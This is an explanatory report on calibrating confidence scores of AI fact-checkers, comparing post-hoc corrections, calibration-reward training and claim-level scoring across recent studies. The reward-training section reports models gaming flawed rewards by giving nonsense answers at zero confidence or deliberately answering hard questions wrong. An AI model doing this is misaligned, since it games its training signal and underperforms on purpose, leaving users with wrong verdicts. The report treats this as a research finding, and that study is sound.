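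Shen tested eleven small models on two sets of questions, for 22 pairs. In eight pairs the fitted temperature reached 100, the highest value the search allowed, and the remaining error was at most 0.03 above this floor. Gemma3-1B, for example, got 25.5% of its science questions right, so its floor was 0.245 (0.5 minus 0.255). Temperature scaling cut its error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.030. Most fact-checkers are right more than half the time overall, but they may not be on every kind of claim. Grok was right about only 49% of the images and videos in the World Cup audit.

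### Why the ranking stays the same

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing for any positive T, and so is Platt scaling if its slope is positive. No strictly increasing correction g can change AUROC. For any two verdicts i and j,

g(cᵢ) > g(cⱼ) exactly when cᵢ > cⱼ, and g(cᵢ) = g(cⱼ) exactly when cᵢ = cⱼ.

AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it doesn't change either.

The verdicts with g(c) ≥ g(t) are exactly those with c ≥ t, so a system that answers only the 60% of claims it is most confident about will answer the same claims, and make the same mistakes, with or without the correction.

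Correcting the scores changes what a threshold means. Suppose a wrong publication costs ten times as much as a review, so the newsroom publishes only verdicts scored above 0.90. With raw scores, the fact-checker in the example publishes its 50 verdicts at 0.95, and ten of them are wrong. If each review costs 1, the mistakes cost 100 and reviewing the other 50 claims costs 50, for a total of 150. After any of the corrections above, no verdict reaches 0.90, so reviewers check all 100 claims at a cost of 100. The correction lowers the total by showing that even the best 50 verdicts aren't reliable enough to publish, not by finding a better 50.

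The proof doesn't cover every correction. Isotonic regression creates ties, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes left only one. Histogram binning can reverse the order of two bins if the lower one has the higher accuracy.

With three labels, even temperature scaling can reorder claims, because the corrected top probability depends on all three original probabilities. For example, suppose one claim has probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and another has 0.51, 0.245 and 0.245. At T = 2, their top probabilities become 0.43 and 0.42, so the first claim now ranks higher.

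### Separate corrections for separate groups

A correction can improve the ranking if it uses information besides the confidence, such as the type of claim. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) worked with Laya, a small model that reads a text and gives a probability to each option in a list. Its overall calibration error was 0.073 on 1,065 synthetic test items. But Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five, and the two errors partly cancelled.

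A single temperature for all the items raised the overall error to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite corrections. A separate temperature for each group cut the average error within groups from 0.143 to 0.073. The separate temperatures also let Laya answer 46.3% of the items, up from 6.9%, with a single threshold aimed at a 10% error rate.

Most of that gain came from separating the groups, not from the temperatures. When Khan and Misri left the raw scores alone and gave each group its own threshold, Laya could answer 45.4% of the items. For a fact-checker, the obvious groups are text and images, or "true" and "false" verdicts. Multicalibration, covered in a later section, extends the idea to many overlapping groups.

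### Scores with little to correct

If a model gives nearly the same confidence every time, a correction can bring calibration error close to zero without making the scores any more useful. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma, Google's medical model, to classify tissue images. It stated the same confidence on 96% of the images and classified 40.6% correctly.

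The fitted temperature was 200, again the highest value the search allowed, and the log score was still improving. Calibration error fell from 0.553 to 0.106, but only because nearly every score had moved to about 0.5, roughly 0.1 above the model's accuracy. Platt scaling and isotonic regression reduced the error to about 0.01, but they gave practically the same score to every image. Their Brier scores were 0.240 and 0.239, and assigning every image the average accuracy also scored 0.240.

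Gemma 3, the general model that MedGemma is based on, was less accurate, but its confidences varied more. After isotonic regression, its Brier score was 0.200, compared with 0.230 for giving every answer the same confidence, so its original scores did contain some useful information.

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, saw a similar effect when models rated texts for qualities such as politeness. They fitted each correction on 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.389 to 0.026 for one DeepSeek model, but it also squeezed the scores into a narrow range around the model's overall accuracy. They therefore prefer temperature scaling, which they say keeps the ranking of the scores.

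Their own figures favor Platt scaling. For that model, the Brier score was 0.157 after Platt scaling and 0.250 after temperature scaling, the same score as a constant confidence of 0.5. Platt scaling preserves the ranking just as well if its slope is positive. When confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, calibrated scores have to be close together, so the narrow range is not a fault of the method.

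Saturated token probabilities cause the same difficulty. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested open models on mathematics problems in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. Qwen3-4B got 93.8% of one set right, and the calibration error of its answer-token probabilities was 0.062, equal to its error rate, so those probabilities were practically 1 on every answer. Isotonic regression lowered the calibration error to 0.019, but reporting 0.938 for every answer would do at least as well. In the VERDI tests, the probability of the verdict word ranked verdicts hardly better than chance, and no strictly increasing correction could change that ranking.

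A stated confidence of exactly 1.0 has infinite log-odds, so it needs a cap here, as it does for the log score. The choice of cap can matter more than the fit. At a temperature of 2, a stated confidence of 1.0 becomes 0.91 if it is first capped at 0.99, but 0.9997 if it is capped at 0.9999999, the cap Sinhal and colleagues used.

### Too few mistakes to learn from

Temperature scaling can also make confidence too high. If the model makes no mistakes on the labelled set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every confidence above 0.5 into 1.0. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen by chance when the labelled set is small. A fact-checker that is right 97% of the time has about a 22% chance (0.97^50) of making no mistakes on 50 labelled claims. They suggest restricting the temperature to 1 or more, so that the correction can never raise confidence, or smoothing the fit slightly.

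The number of the model's mistakes in the labelled set may matter more than the number of claims. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples already reduced calibration error substantially, but that easier problems needed more examples, because a small random sample of them contains few confident errors. They suggest labelling more of the cases where the model is likely to be wrong. However, a labelled set with extra mistakes makes the corrected confidences too low unless the developer reweights it. Choosing claims by the model's raw confidence is safer, because it doesn't change the accuracy at each level of confidence.

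### When a correction stops fitting

A correction assumes that new claims resemble the labelled ones used to fit it. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, fitted a temperature on clear photographs of food. The model identified 99% of the dishes, but its stated confidence was only about 0.9, so the fitted temperature was 0.5, which raises confidence. The correction reduced calibration error on clear photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. On very dark photographs, accuracy dropped to 22% while stated confidence hardly changed. There, the correction raised confidence to about 0.98 and calibration error from 0.650 to 0.756.

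Ma and colleagues moved corrections between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems. For a Llama model, a temperature fitted on the easier set lowered the calibration error on the harder set by 0.083, but one fitted on the harder set raised the error on the easier set by 0.213. Moving a correction between models was riskier. With a temperature fitted to Qwen's answers, Llama's error on the easier set rose from about 0.17 to 0.82. The new error nearly equals Llama's accuracy, so its corrected confidences must have been close to zero.

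Shen compared shared and separate temperatures on the 14 pairs of model and task where temperature scaling could work. The average calibration error was 0.157 with one temperature for all pairs, 0.155 with one for each task and 0.072 with one for each pair. A newsroom therefore needs to fit a new temperature when it changes models, or when a model changes under the same name, as Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have done in the citation test. A later section covers corrections for a change in the share of false claims.

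### Choosing a method

Khan and Misri estimate how many labelled items per group each method needs to get its error about as low as temperature scaling's. Laya was wrong on roughly 30% of their items. If the requirement depends on the number of mistakes, a more accurate fact-checker needs many more labels, and the last column gives a rough conversion.

| Method | Items needed for Laya | Mistakes among them | Claims needed at 97% accuracy |
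|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | 3 | 100 |
| Platt | 20 | 6 | 200 |
| Histogram | 40 | 12 | 400 |
| Isotonic | 80 | 24 | 800 |

With 320 items per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error of the four. This agrees with the largest comparison, *CalArena* by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), which covers nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, though none on language models. In that comparison, smooth functions of the log-odds, including Platt scaling, did best overall on two-label tasks. Applying Platt scaling directly to the probabilities, as one popular software library does, worked less well.

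Platt scaling on the log-odds is a sensible default for stated confidence if the developer has a few hundred labelled claims. Temperature scaling works better with fewer labels, provided the scores are spread out and the system is right more than half the time. If the model uses only three or four numbers, the developer can replace each number with its measured accuracy, as long as each has enough labelled verdicts. Isotonic regression makes sense when there are thousands of labelled claims and the log-odds methods can't fit the shape of the reliability diagram.

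The best single check on any correction method is the Brier score on fresh claims. Berta and colleagues point out that a function of the scores alone can't add information about which verdicts are right, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration. If the function merges scores that usefully separated more reliable verdicts from less reliable ones, the Brier score gets worse. In their experiments, binning methods often looked good on calibration error but had worse Brier scores than the uncorrected model. The corrected scores should also have a better Brier score than a constant equal to the system's accuracy. If they don't, further correction of the same scores is unlikely to help, and the developer needs a different source of confidence, such as agreement among repeated runs.

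## Can a model be trained to state calibrated confidence?

Training changes how a model produces its confidence numbers, so it can improve how well they separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Post-hoc correction usually can't do this, because it only adjusts the numbers after the model has given them. Most recent training methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely, so the result depends on what the score rewards.

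### Why a reward for correctness isn't enough

The standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p, whatever confidence the model states. A model that always states 1.0 gets the same expected reward as one that states its true chances, so the reward gives it no reason to express doubt.

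Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. Their method is called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = z − (c − z)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. The expected penalty, derived in the section on measurement, is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest at c = p. At a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, while stating 1.0 has 0.30. The expected reward for the whole response is

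p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

which is 0.49 for stating 0.7 and 0.40 for stating 1.0. An honest confidence earns p² on average, and p² rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

### Rewards that favor wrong answers

Without the z term, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. The model can then avoid any penalty by giving a nonsense answer at confidence 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Brier penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets. A fact-checker trained on claims labelled only true or false could avoid the penalty in the same way by answering "not enough evidence" at confidence 0.

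Doubling the penalty can give the model a higher reward for getting hard questions wrong on purpose. The expected reward for stating its confidence honestly becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. On one question set, Tan and colleagues found that accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on another set but hardly changed on the remaining two.

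Some rewards penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, but still give the highest expected score for stating the true probability of being right. They might suit a newsroom, where publishing an error does more harm than an unnecessary review. One such reward gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 0.7 probability of being right, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. The Brier reward falls by 0.04 in both cases. But the asymmetric reward reduced accuracy on the easiest questions in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%, so it needs testing before use.

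The Brier score also works in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with known targets. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies it to the probability a model assigns to each confidence number it could write, and proves that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest p.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones. As in fact-checking, the model had to notice when evidence was missing. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in the answer.

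The last three columns below are averages over six other sets of questions, on general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
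| Same, with a second model to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On both sides of the table, the calibration error after training with the correctness reward equals the share of wrong answers, so the model must have stated a confidence close to 1.0 for nearly every answer. RLCR removed most of that error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

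The improvement in the Brier score is less dramatic. RLCR scored 0.21 on HotpotQA, and giving every answer the same confidence of 0.621, RLCR's overall accuracy, would score about 0.235. RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 on other subjects is much too high to trust its stated confidence there.

RLCR's advantage over a second model disappeared in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, both methods had a calibration error of 0.10, but the second model ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR matched that ranking when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

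Most of the gain came from the reward, not from prompting the model to analyze its uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

### Why models keep writing the same few numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model actually writes. As the section on measurement described, Wang, Luo and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely write a number below 0.5, even when they are wrong. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior and show that it slows training. The strength with which training pushes a number up or down is

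(probability of writing the number) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 in 98% of its answers to a question and 0.40 in 0.1% of them. Even if 0.40 is the right confidence, training pushes the model towards it only very slightly, and there is less than a 1% chance that 0.40 appears in any of eight sampled responses. If a model's true chance of being right is 0.3 and the lowest confidence it states is 0.8, its expected squared error can't fall below 0.3 × 0.7 + (0.8 − 0.3)², or 0.46.

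After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B was 39 percentage points less accurate on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that confidence scores also cluster in a narrow range on programming tasks, even after training with calibration rewards. It proposes computing the confidence inside the model instead of having the model write it as text, so that training can adjust the number without the model first having to sample a better one.

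The remedy that Wang, Luo and colleagues propose, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each of 36,915 mathematics problems 50 times, and a program marks the answers.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the response's own mark (1 or 0). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, right responses get 0.70 and wrong ones 0.20. These targets still average 0.40.
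3. The researchers pick equal numbers of responses for each target from 0.00 to 1.00. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns the target confidence from every response, but learns the reasoning and answer only from correct ones, so that it doesn't copy its own mistakes.

The results for Qwen3-8B are averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other reasoning and knowledge.

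| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 59% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT also improved the average calibration error and AUROC of the other four reinforcement learning methods tested. One was DCPO, which trains reasoning and confidence separately (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026). CalibSFT reduced DCPO's calibration error from 0.29 to 0.09 on the hard mathematics test. Calibration error fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and test.

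The crowded starting point seems to limit RLCR without preventing it from working. AUROC didn't rise in the training curves, but RLCR alone raised it from 0.72 to 0.82 on the mathematics tests.

The results were weakest on the questions most relevant to fact-checking. On three sets of factual questions (PopQA, NQOpen and WebQuestions), the model with both kinds of training got 21% to 25% right and had calibration errors of 0.31 to 0.36. Training on mathematics didn't teach the model how often it gets facts wrong.

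The better ranking lets the system answer more questions under an error limit. When at most 10% of the answers to mathematics questions could be wrong, adding CalibSFT to RLCR raised the share of questions it could answer from 31% to 63%. On other subjects, with a limit of 20%, RLCR alone couldn't answer any questions, while RLCR with CalibSFT could answer 20% of them.

### Stating doubt in words

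Training a model to express suitable doubt in its wording is called linguistic calibration. In 2022, Mielke and colleagues used a probe to estimate whether a chatbot's answer was right and trained the chatbot to word the answer with matching confidence. In 2024, Band and colleagues applied the idea to longer texts, rewarding the model according to how good a simulated reader's forecasts were after reading its text. Yang lists their method among the proposed remedies for poor calibration.

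Wording can match a model's internal confidence and still mislead. If a model is internally 90% sure and writes "almost certainly", its wording is faithful, but the model is overconfident if such answers are right only 60% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses two Brier-like rewards, one comparing the stated confidence with the model's internal confidence and the other comparing it with whether the answer is correct.

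Words are also coarser than numbers. When Wang, Luo and colleagues had the model choose between "low", "medium" and "high", its calibration error on mathematics after both stages of training was 0.16, compared with 0.09 when it gave two-decimal numbers. Part of the difference comes from scoring "high" as 0.75 regardless of how reliable those answers were. Even with a better conversion from words to numbers, a newsroom that requires 0.95 confidence to publish couldn't separate the most reliable "high" verdicts from the others.

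*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) has the model make a vaguer claim instead of hedging a precise one. An uncertain model might say that the largest US city is "a coastal city" instead of "possibly Los Angeles". The method samples many answers, groups them by meaning and writes a claim broad enough to cover several groups. Labelled examples determine how broad the claim must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. This is useful for text that a model writes itself, but a fact-checker can't make someone else's claim vaguer before judging it.

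For long texts, *LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence and bases the reward on a fact-check of that sentence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) warns that rewarding factual accuracy and calibration together can give a weak training signal. In its experiments, the calibration reward rose mainly because the model wrote more correct claims, not because its confidence became better calibrated.

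### Training compared with post-hoc correction

| | Post-hoc correction | Training with a calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Confidence scores | Model weights, or a service that allows this kind of training |
| Labelled examples | Tens to hundreds for the simplest methods | 20,000 questions in the main RLCR experiment |
| Computation | Negligible | 127 GPU-hours for one 8-billion-parameter model |
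| Ranking of verdicts | Usually unchanged | Can improve |
| New topics | Often needs refitting | Calibration error of 0.21 and 0.31 in the two RLCR experiments |

The GPU-hours are for RLCR on Qwen3-8B. CalibSFT's fine-tuning adds only 9 GPU-hours, but generating 50 responses per problem takes another 147, or 32 with ten responses per problem. A developer can reuse the responses for other training methods, but not for a different model.

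The two RLCR experiments leave some doubt about whether training is worth the effort. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the correctness-trained model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69. The token probability had a calibration error of 0.36, but Platt scaling might have removed much of that with very little computation, and the main comparison doesn't include it. RLCR had a clearer advantage on other subjects, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the token probability.

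A developer should probably try post-hoc correction first and consider training if the corrected scores still rank verdicts poorly. A developer can also do both, since Platt scaling can be applied to a trained model's stated confidence like any other score.

### Tests on fact-checking verdicts

The main evidence for calibration rewards comes from question answering and mathematics, whereas post-hoc correction has been tested directly on fact-checking verdicts. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) fitted a temperature to a fact-checking model using 9,999 labelled claims, which improved the model's calibration from an initial error of 0.114.

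Some fact-checking models are trained by reinforcement learning with no reward for calibration. *Veri-R1* rewards correct labels, good evidence and the right format, while *ThinknCheck* (2026) rewards format and accuracy. *ThinknCheck* also gives claims whose correct answer is "no" 3.7 times the weight of those whose answer is "yes". With those weights, answering "no" gets more reward on average than answering "yes" whenever "no" has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A model trained this way should give some "no" verdicts that are probably wrong, so calibrated confidence would matter even more.

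The closest test of a calibration reward on verdicts is in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026). Its Qwen3 models read a claim and evidence from sources labelled as high or low trust, then give a verdict and a confidence. One version of the reward adds a term for confidence that matches correctness, but it also adds three other terms, so the experiment can't isolate the calibration term's effect. The main results cover accuracy, which barely changed (62.5% against 61.7%), and the models' responses to the trust labels, but not calibration error.

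The experiment does show a risk of training on a narrow set of claims. Su and colleagues swapped the high and low trust labels without changing the evidence. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the swap changed 10.5% of confident verdicts before ordinary reinforcement learning and 15.0% after it. Among the 311 training claims, every one with a low-trust source was false, so the model may have learned to rely on the label. A calibration reward on the same claims could reinforce that reliance, because the label does predict the right verdict there.

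Tan and colleagues leave open how to reward a model that gives three-label verdicts when the evidence is missing. A developer could reward it for answering "not enough information" with full confidence, or for making its best guess with a confidence near zero. A fact-checker that treats missing evidence as a finding in its own right needs the first kind of answer, but the reward can teach the model to give it only if some training claims are labeled "not enough information."

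## How do splitting a text into claims and searching for evidence affect confidence?

A fact-checker given a speech or an article first has to choose which claims to check, then find evidence for them. Every step from the text to the final score can introduce mistakes that the confidence doesn't reflect.

### Selecting the claims

The first filter scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for check-worthiness, meaning how much it deserves a fact-check. These scores can be miscalibrated, just as confidence in a verdict can. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) tested such scores on sentences from the 2016 US presidential debates. Human annotators had marked 26.5% of the sentences as worth checking, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, marked 65.7%.

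Their correction, NN-PPI, finds the k labelled sentences closest in meaning to the new one and adds the model's average error on them:

corrected score = model's score + average of (label − model's score) over the k neighbours

For example, a model might give a sentence a score of 0.8 for being worth checking, and give its three nearest neighbours 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, although only the first was worth checking. The errors on the neighbours are 0.1, −0.8 and −0.7. Adding their average to the sentence's score lowers it to 0.33, so the sentence is no longer selected for checking. Unlike Platt scaling, this method can lower scores on one topic and raise them on another.

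With ten neighbours, Gemma's weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for both labels, rose from 0.568 to 0.760, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 0.843 to 0.846. Averaging the neighbours' labels without using the model gave about 0.71, so most of Gemma's gain came from the labelled examples.

Amatya and colleagues call this calibration but don't report calibration error. The corrected scores can't all be probabilities, because they can be negative. With three neighbours, the score for "I have no loans from Russia" fell from 0.30 to −0.33, although the annotators had marked the claim as worth checking. On the debates, the method's 95% intervals contained the right label only 47% to 65% of the time.

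A sentence that the filter drops never gets a verdict, so no later confidence score covers it. Without correction, Gemma dropped 10% of the sentences worth checking. The filter also changes the mix of claims that reach the verdict stage, so a developer should fit any post-hoc correction on claims that have passed through it.

### One number for a long text

Suppose a paragraph makes four independent claims, each with a 0.9 chance of being true. The mean of these probabilities, 0.9, is the share of claims that should turn out true, but the chance that the paragraph contains no errors is their product, 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In an article with ten such claims, the mean is still 0.9 but the product falls to 0.35. An editor who took the mean as the chance of an error-free article would expect mistakes in one article out of ten, but would find them in about two out of three.

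When a model gives one confidence score for a whole text, the fact it is most confident in may influence that score the most. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, compared five older models' confidence in whole answers with their confidence in each separate fact. The whole-answer scores had nearly the same distribution as the highest fact score in each answer.

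The fact-level calibration error multiplies each fact's correctness by its relevance to the question, averages the results over the answer, and compares that average with the average confidence. A true but irrelevant fact therefore counts as if it were wrong, and overconfidence in one fact can cancel underconfidence in another, so the metric doesn't quite measure the calibration of single facts.

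In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the usual definition of calibration to each claim separately and found higher errors than for whole responses. For biographies written by Mistral-7B, one type of confidence score had a calibration error of 0.248 on single claims, but only 0.083 when the scores were averaged over each biography and compared with its share of true claims. The lower figure would mislead a newsroom that has to correct individual sentences.

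The best score in their tests was the share of extra sampled responses that support a claim. A variant ignores responses that don't mention the claim and takes the share of the rest that support it rather than contradict it. If two of ten responses support a detail and the other eight don't mention it, the basic score is 0.2 and the variant is 1.0. On Llama 3 8B's biographies, the calibration error was 0.100 for the basic score and 0.374 for the variant. A detail that the model seldom repeats is probably made up, so its absence from other responses is evidence against it.

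A developer may also have two scores for one claim, such as this share and P(True). A plain average treats scores of 0 and 1 the same as scores of 0.4 and 0.6, although the first pair disagrees completely. One of the combinations that Zhang and colleagues propose shifts weight towards the lower score as the gap grows. With equal starting weights and their example constant of 0.1, it works out as

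combined score = average − 0.1 × (difference between the scores)²

which gives 0.40 for the first pair and 0.496 for the second. Combining scores of different kinds helped more than combining similar ones. Multiplying the two scores, one of the simpler rules they compare, has no clear meaning as a probability, because both estimate the chance of the same event.

### Does scoring each claim improve calibration?

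Abbasli and colleagues tested a full claim-level method in August 2026. GPT-4o-mini splits each response into self-contained claims of at most 15 words, and the method scores each one:

confidence = α × frequency + (1 − α) × verification

Frequency is the share of sampled responses that contain the claim. Verification is a stated confidence or, for open models, an average token probability. The researchers choose α for each model and then apply temperature or Platt scaling to the claim scores. The table compares the method's calibration error with that of the whole answer's token probability, before and after temperature scaling.

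| Model | TriviaQA: claims | Uncorrected | Temperature | TruthfulQA: claims | Uncorrected | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.412 | 0.277 | 0.118 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.200 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.506 | 0.386 | 0.154 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.376 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.126 | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.419 | 0.187 | 0.066 |

Claim scoring did worse than the uncorrected baseline in six of the eight comparisons, including both for Llama, and worse than temperature scaling in seven. GPT-4o's 0.006 on trivia was an exception, but its Brier score and AUROC were still worse than the baseline's, as the section on measurement described. TriviaQA asks for short facts, so the test gives little evidence about long texts that mix true and false claims, where splitting should help most.

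The researchers blame the TruthfulQA results on questions with false premises, where GPT-4o makes fluent but wrong claims and the method reproduces its misplaced confidence. Their other figures don't fit that explanation. GPT-4o's claim scores ranked its TruthfulQA answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.370, yet the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was only 0.002. With such a poor ranking, the average could be that low only if nearly every answer was graded as correct. The calibration error of 0.412 would then come from too little confidence.

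### Searching only when the model is unsure

A pipeline can also use confidence to decide whether a search is worthwhile. Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency (PCC), which Wang, Khalid and colleagues introduced in January 2026, computes two scores from the model's internal knowledge.

Certainty compares the total probabilities of the "True" and "False" tokens:

certainty = |p(True) − p(False)|, or 1 if the two likeliest tokens stand for the same verdict

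In the Sydney example, certainty is 0.90 − 0.06, or 0.84. The exception for matching tokens can badly overstate certainty. If "False" has a probability of 0.30, "false" 0.25, "True" 0.24 and "true" 0.21, the probability is split almost evenly between the two answers, but certainty is 1 because the top two tokens give the same answer.

For consistency, the model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and equally many on the assumption that it is false. A second model then estimates how likely each pair of explanations is to contradict each other:

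consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction over all pairs

A model that has learned Australia's capital tends to name Canberra whichever assumption the prompt contains, so its explanations agree. If it hasn't learned the capital, it may generate arguments for whichever assumption it is given. But explanations can also agree because they are too vague to contradict each other.

PCC combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score:

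PCC = 2 × certainty × consistency / (certainty + consistency)

A certainty of 0.84 and a consistency of 0.20 give 0.32, where a plain average would give 0.52. For the calibration tests, the researchers first convert certainty into a probability. To choose a search strategy, they keep the two scores separate and compare each with a threshold:

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
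| High | High | Answers from memory |
| High | Low | Searches for evidence on the point where its explanations contradict each other most |
| Low | High | Asks itself what information is missing and searches for that |
| Low | Low | Runs a deep search, with repeated rounds of queries and reflection |

PCC, which combines certainty and consistency, had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. With Gemini-2.5-Pro on SciFact, the error was 12.9 percentage points for PCC and 23.5 for stated confidence. Consistency alone had a lower error than PCC in nine of the 15 combinations, including this one (10.6 points), so adding certainty often made calibration worse.

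The full system also gave better verdicts than FIRE, which uses stated confidence to decide when to search. With GPT-4o, F1 on false claims rose from 0.66 to 0.76 on HoVER, where checking a claim requires several linked facts. On SciFact it rose from 0.58 to 0.62, but this difference could be due to chance because the sample had only 187 claims.

Matching the type of search to the type of doubt has less support. The paper recommends a deep search when certainty is low and consistency is high, but in its own table the narrower search did better in that case on two of three datasets. The narrower search also did better on all three when certainty was high and consistency was low.

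PCC measures confidence before any search, and the paper doesn't test whether verdicts are well calibrated after a search. Answering from memory is also risky for news, since a model's answers can show high certainty and consistency about a fact that has changed since its training.

### When evidence raises confidence in a wrong answer

Useful evidence should make a system more confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that web search made a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, more confident in its wrong answers too. The confidence figures below cover only questions the model got wrong in all three settings.

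| Setting | Natural Questions: accuracy | Confidence when wrong | HotpotQA: accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 15.5% | 0.879 | 18.7% | 0.859 |
| Prompted to search | 34.3% | 0.901 | 22.4% | 0.911 |
| Trained to search | 43.1% | 0.948 | 27.4% | 0.967 |

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose by 28 percentage points and confidence in wrong answers by only 7, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy probably shrank. The table therefore doesn't quite show the marked loss of calibration that Xuan and colleagues describe. The danger for a newsroom is that the model's confidence in its remaining mistakes is closer to the threshold for publication.

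The effect on confidence seems to depend on the kind of tool. On one set of mathematics problems, the same model's confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.971 to 0.890 when it could run code. A program's output can directly contradict the model's answer, whereas a search usually returns something that looks relevant.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested which kinds of evidence make calibration worse. They gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, the models' confidence stayed about the same, but calibration error rose by an average of 32% for one model and 35% for the other. When the extra passages were irrelevant to the question, average confidence rose, seemingly because the models treated more text as more support.

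To correct this, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples that teach them to ignore irrelevant passages and to fall back on their own knowledge when passages conflict. Calibration improved, but falling back on the model's own knowledge is a poor fit for fact-checking. If two reports about yesterday's vote conflict, the model can't determine from memory which is right, and an editor needs to know that they conflict.

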